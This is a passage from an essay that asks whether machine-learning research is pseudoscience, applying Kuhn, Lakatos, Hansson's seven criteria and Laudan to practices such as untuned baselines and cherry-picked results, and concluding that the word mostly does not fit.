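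Benchmarks give machine-learning researchers shared standards of success, but Kuhn's comparison also depends on how they respond to failures. A researcher who tries different learning rates and seeds until a network trains well, and then moves on, is practising a craft. But unlike an astrologer, the researcher controls nearly every possible cause of a failure and can change one at a time. When Muon's speedup shrank on larger models, Qiu and colleagues suspected the rule for scaling its settings, changed the rule and recovered most of the speedup. This is puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense, though the same researcher may do both this and craft work in one week.

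In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) compare Kuhn's paradigms, the shared achievements and assumptions that guide a science, with "model types" such as neural networks and support vector machines. Researchers committed to a model type work on the problems it handles badly, look for solutions within it, and build the datasets and tools it needs. They also come to judge methods differently. Which method is better depends on the test, because some do better with little data and others with a lot. Dotan and Milli argue that the 2012 ImageNet contest encouraged people both to adopt deep learning and to evaluate methods with large datasets and powerful computers, the conditions that suit deep learning best. The computation used for the field's landmark results doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards.

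Deep learning partly shaped the field's shared standards, which is a good reason to distrust claims that it won a neutral contest. But this is not a sign of pseudoscience. Kuhn describes the standards for solving a puzzle as belonging to a particular group at a particular time.

Popper objected that astrologers solved puzzles too, and that Kuhn had replaced a rational criterion with a sociological one. His objection matters here because a community could agree on a leaderboard, compete on it for decades and learn nothing about anything else. In image classification, the evidence against this is that models kept their ranking on rebuilt test sets, which were not part of the agreed puzzle. Shared standards alone would not have shown that the field had learned anything beyond that puzzle.

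### Lakatos and new facts

Imre Lakatos thought, with good reason, that Popper underestimated how stubborn scientists are. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), he pointed out that a physicist had apparently refuted Einstein's relativity in the year it was published. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, which consist of a "hard core" of central ideas and a "protective belt" of adjustable assumptions. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and might propose that an unknown planet is pulling the first one off course.

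Such rescues are acceptable in a progressive programme, which predicts surprising new facts that turn out to be true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared on schedule after his death. In a degenerating programme, supporters only adjust the theory to fit facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrial society and later found reasons why it had happened in Russia.

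Dotan and Milli see a similar protective habit in deep learning, whose supporters can blame a network's disappointing results on a shortage of data or computation. But deep learning has no obvious hard core, because a model type is not made of hypotheses in the way that a research programme is. The nearest candidate may be the idea that general learning methods keep improving as networks, data and computation grow. Blaming a shortage of computation implied a prediction that could have failed, though it can sound like an excuse. Larger networks did improve, and scaling laws predicted by how much. Lakatos counts a defence of a theory as progress if it leads to a successful new prediction.

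Record scores are much weaker support for a theory than successful new predictions. Lakatos remarked that Newton's theory gains nothing each time another stone falls to the ground, and a small improvement from an added component is a similarly poor test of any theory. The explanations of batch normalisation also began by accounting for a known fact, that the method sped up training. They became more valuable when researchers derived further consequences from them and checked those.

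Lakatos advised patience with young programmes, which may need decades before they make successful predictions. This supports LeCun's complaint that researchers gave up on neural networks too soon. Lakatos also thought it honest to stay with a failing programme and try to improve it, as long as its record is public. Machine-learning researchers often don't meet that condition, because they seldom publish failed runs or results on datasets where a new method did worse than its rivals.

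### Hansson's seven criteria

Trosten relies on seven criteria that Hansson first published in 1983, rather than on any of these tests. The table gives each criterion and the practice Trosten matches with it.

| Criterion | Hansson's meaning | Trosten's match in deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in authority | Certain people have a special ability to determine the truth, and others must accept their judgment | Less scrutiny of work from famous laboratories, journals and conferences |
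| Unrepeatable experiments | Reliance on experiments that others cannot repeat with the same outcome | Missing code and missing details of methods and data |
| Handpicked examples | Use of examples that do not represent the general category | Cherry-picking and overfitting to the test set |
| Unwillingness to test | Failure to test a theory when a test is possible | Single runs without significance tests, and unsupported explanations |
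| Disregard of refuting information | Neglect of observations or experiments that conflict with the theory | Cherry-picking and overfitting to the test set |
| Built-in subterfuge | Tests arranged so that they can only confirm the theory | Cherry-picking and overfitting to the test set |
| Explanations abandoned without replacement | Giving up tenable explanations for a theory that leaves much more unexplained | None |

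Trosten considers only two of the criteria, unrepeatable experiments and unwillingness to test, directly recognisable in published work. Trosten hypothesises that four others occur "behind the scenes".

Machine-learning research only loosely fits Hansson's criterion of unrepeatable experiments. Missing code makes an experiment hard to repeat, but the criterion concerns experiments that give other people a different result. When Wang and colleagues had people remeasure published scores, about one in eight came out different. This is a real problem, but a much smaller one than Trosten's label suggests.

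Closed commercial models fit the description of pseudoscience better, because outsiders may be unable to repeat the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen treat openness as the mark of science, and call commercial research pseudoscientific if the company prevents other scientists from using or evaluating it, even if the work is flawless. By that standard, OpenAI's secretive but accurate forecast for GPT-4 would be pseudoscience, while a careless paper with public code could pass. The proposal helps identify results that outsiders can check, but it is a poor guide to whether those results are right.

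Trosten counts both weak tests and missing tests as unwillingness to test. A benchmark comparison based on one run is still a test, because the new method could lose. An unchecked explanation is much closer to what Hansson describes, particularly when checking it would be as easy as pasting leaves onto new backgrounds. Even then, "unwillingness" suggests resistance. Herrmann and colleagues, who criticize the field severely, do not think individuals caused its faults deliberately. They blame a general lack of awareness and pressure to publish positive results.

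The case that machine-learning research relies on belief in authority is weak. Reviewers may well favour famous laboratories, but that is very different from having to accept a master's judgment. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned OpenAI's advice on model size about two years after it appeared, and other researchers found the mistake in Adam's proof despite the method's popularity.

Cherry-picking clearly fits the criterion of handpicked examples, and Trosten also counts it under built-in subterfuge and disregard of refuting information. It can amount to subterfuge in extreme cases. If a group tries a worthless method on several datasets and reports only a win, its test can hardly fail, though anyone with the code can run the method on the other datasets. A group that hides its losses does disregard refuting information, but the field as a whole does not, since its leading conferences publish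 retests. Listing one habit under three criteria makes the charge look broader without adding evidence, and Trosten's survey did not measure cherry-picking.

Trosten leaves out the seventh criterion, which concerns abandoning tenable explanations. A critic could apply it to researchers who moved from support vector machines to neural networks, because they gave up methods that came with proofs for methods that nobody could fully explain. That objection resembles Rahimi's complaint, but the proofs still hold for the older methods, so the researchers changed tools without abandoning a tenable explanation.

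### The missing doctrine

Hansson gives his list as one example of the many that philosophers have drawn up, not as his definition of pseudoscience, so meeting all seven of its criteria would not prove that machine-learning research is pseudoscience. Angelo Fasce found 70 different criteria in 21 such lists. Hansson does not say how many of his seven a field must meet, and he agrees with another philosopher that established sciences have some of the same defects.

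Under his definition, a pseudoscientific claim must be unscientific and must belong to a doctrine whose main supporters try to create the impression that it represents the most reliable knowledge of its subject. He suggests treating a claim as unscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available.

Hansson uses three imaginary biochemists to explain why pseudoscience must involve a doctrine. The first misreads a single experiment and concludes that a certain protein is essential for muscle contraction. The second does one sloppy experiment after another and always finds that the protein has a role that other scientists reject. The third is just as sloppy, but works on many topics and promotes no unorthodox theory. Hansson says that people would normally call the second biochemist's work pseudoscience and the work of the other two bad science.

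Most of the faults in machine-learning papers resemble those of the last biochemist. The leaf group may have been careless about its baseline, and may be equally careless in its next paper on another component, but it is not promoting a rejected theory of leaves or networks. Trosten quotes Hansson's requirement of "a sustained effort to promote standpoints different from those that have scientific legitimacy" and calls the deviant doctrine a key characteristic of pseudoscience, but never names such a doctrine in deep learning.

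The missing doctrine might be methodological: that a higher score from one run on a few datasets proves a method superior. Statisticians reject this inference, but many papers rely on it and reviewers reward them. This is the best repair of Trosten's argument, but it treats a habit as a belief. Ferenc Huszár thought that researchers who report only their best experiments probably know that doing so is wrong when testing a hypothesis. NeurIPS also asks authors about error bars in its checklist. Recht argues against such requirements, but he does so openly.

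The word "pseudoscience" fits much better where researchers use machine learning to support a deviant doctrine. In the studies of faces that Andrews and colleagues criticise, a network's high score makes a discredited theory of human character look scientific.

It may also take someone other than a philosopher to decide whether a particular case meets the definition. Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, compares the task to medicine. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but it can take a specialist to determine whether a patient has one. Similarly, philosophers can define pseudoscience, but chemists have to judge whether a claim about chemical reactions is unreasonable. This is awkward for machine learning, because the experts on training neural networks are the people whose work is in question. Statisticians can give an outside opinion on how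 the experiments are analysed, though not on everything else. Donoho and Gelman, the two statisticians who have featured most in this dispute, disagree about how much the field needs to improve, as one would expect if scientific quality comes in degrees, as Hansson argues.

### Bad science, young science and engineering

If "pseudoscience" is usually the wrong word, a paper that draws a general conclusion from an unfair comparison could instead be called "bad science". But not every paper tries to establish a general conclusion. Herrmann and colleagues place machine learning between formal science, engineering and empirical science, which have different standards. A theorem needs a proof, a leaf-recognition app needs to work for its users, and a claim that gates improve image networks needs experiments that support the generalisation. The leaf group's work could be both good engineering and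 bad empirical science.

Calling the work engineering does not excuse every fault. Hansson counts a mechanic's search for the defect in a broken machine as a fact-finding practice that shares science's aim of finding out how things are. A mechanic who replaces five parts at once and credits the last one may have fixed the car, but doesn't know what was wrong with it. The leaf group makes the same mistake if it adds a gate, changes the learning rate and credits the gate for any improvement.

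The label "immature science" fits machine learning's lack of a theory of deep learning better than it fits the field's careless comparisons. Lakatos was right that a theory may take decades to develop. But researchers did not need a theory of deep learning to make careful comparisons, and Langley was already asking for them in 1988.

Herrmann and colleagues borrow another term, "cargo cult science", from a 1974 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman meant research that follows the outward forms of scientific investigation but lacks something essential. He wanted experimenters to report everything that might make their results invalid, including other possible causes. The term describes a paper with an impressive table and an untuned baseline very well, even if its authors promote no doctrine. Herrmann and colleagues use it to warn about tendencies in machine learning, without applying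 it to the whole field.

### Whether to keep the word

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1983 that people should stop using the word "pseudoscience". He thought that no criterion separated all the sciences from all the pseudosciences, and that the word was an empty term of abuse. He proposed asking instead whether the evidence for each claim was reliable. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, say that Laudan's criticism put the subject out of fashion for decades.

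Hansson replies that Laudan wanted an unreasonably precise and permanent boundary. People usefully distinguish well-written texts from badly written ones, even though some fall in between. He also thinks that calling astrology "unreliable" instead of "pseudoscientific" would change little except the vocabulary. The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers it important to tell real science from pseudoscience, but thinks it matters little for knowledge where science borders on philosophy, history or everyday reasoning. By that distinction, whether the leaf paper's comparison supports its conclusion matters more than whether to file the paper under science or engineering, which is mostly a border question.

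For single claims, Laudan's advice is still the best. Hansson himself says that an otherwise reliable chemistry book with a wrong account of DNA is not pseudoscientific, because the error does not belong to any pseudoscientific doctrine. A false claim about an optimizer should likewise be called false rather than pseudoscientific. Calling the whole optimizer literature pseudoscience would also hide the retests' most useful finding, that the claim for Soap was much sounder than the claim for Sophia.

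The term "pseudoscience" fits the whole field even less well. Some of the field's risky predictions came true, and its researchers publish corrections of one another's work. Hansson cites the philosopher Tom Settle's argument that science depends more on criticism built into institutions than on the critical attitude of each scientist. Machine learning could use more of this institutional criticism, but its researchers share code and publicly retest results, and its conferences accept both kinds of work. Individual researchers can be biased towards their own methods without making the field a pseudoscience, as long as their rivals can and do check their work.

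The best case for keeping the word "pseudoscience" concerns common practices. Hansson defends having a separate term because pseudoscience resists correction in a way that ordinary error does not. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will probably give in to good arguments, whereas a typical creationist will avoid them. Machine-learning researchers have mostly accepted correction on particular claims, as when some of Wen's group revised their view of Muon, but they have been much slower to change how they compare methods. Herrmann and colleagues list decades of warnings about the field's experiments, and find it especially worrying that so many people had already given them. If polite criticism has failed for that long, a harsher word might at least convey that the problem goes beyond a few isolated slips.

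Publishing incentives, however, offer a more ordinary explanation for why these habits persist. Trosten calls a record score "a golden ticket to publication" and says that reviewers often reject simple methods for lack of novelty even when they work as well as complicated ones. Researchers who respond to such incentives are not defending a doctrine against the evidence. Hansson observes that people seldom use "pseudoscience" even for fraud that scientists commit to advance their careers, since such fraud usually supports accepted theories. Leaving a baseline untuned is a lesser fault than fraud, so it would be strange to call it pseudoscience.

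There is little evidence that insults work better than polite criticism. McDermott wrote of "crackpottery" in 1976 and Rahimi spoke of alchemy in 2017, but retests in 2025 still found untuned baselines. A reviewer's comment that the baseline needs its own learning-rate search is more useful than the word "pseudoscience", because it tells the authors what to do next instead of giving them something to argue about.
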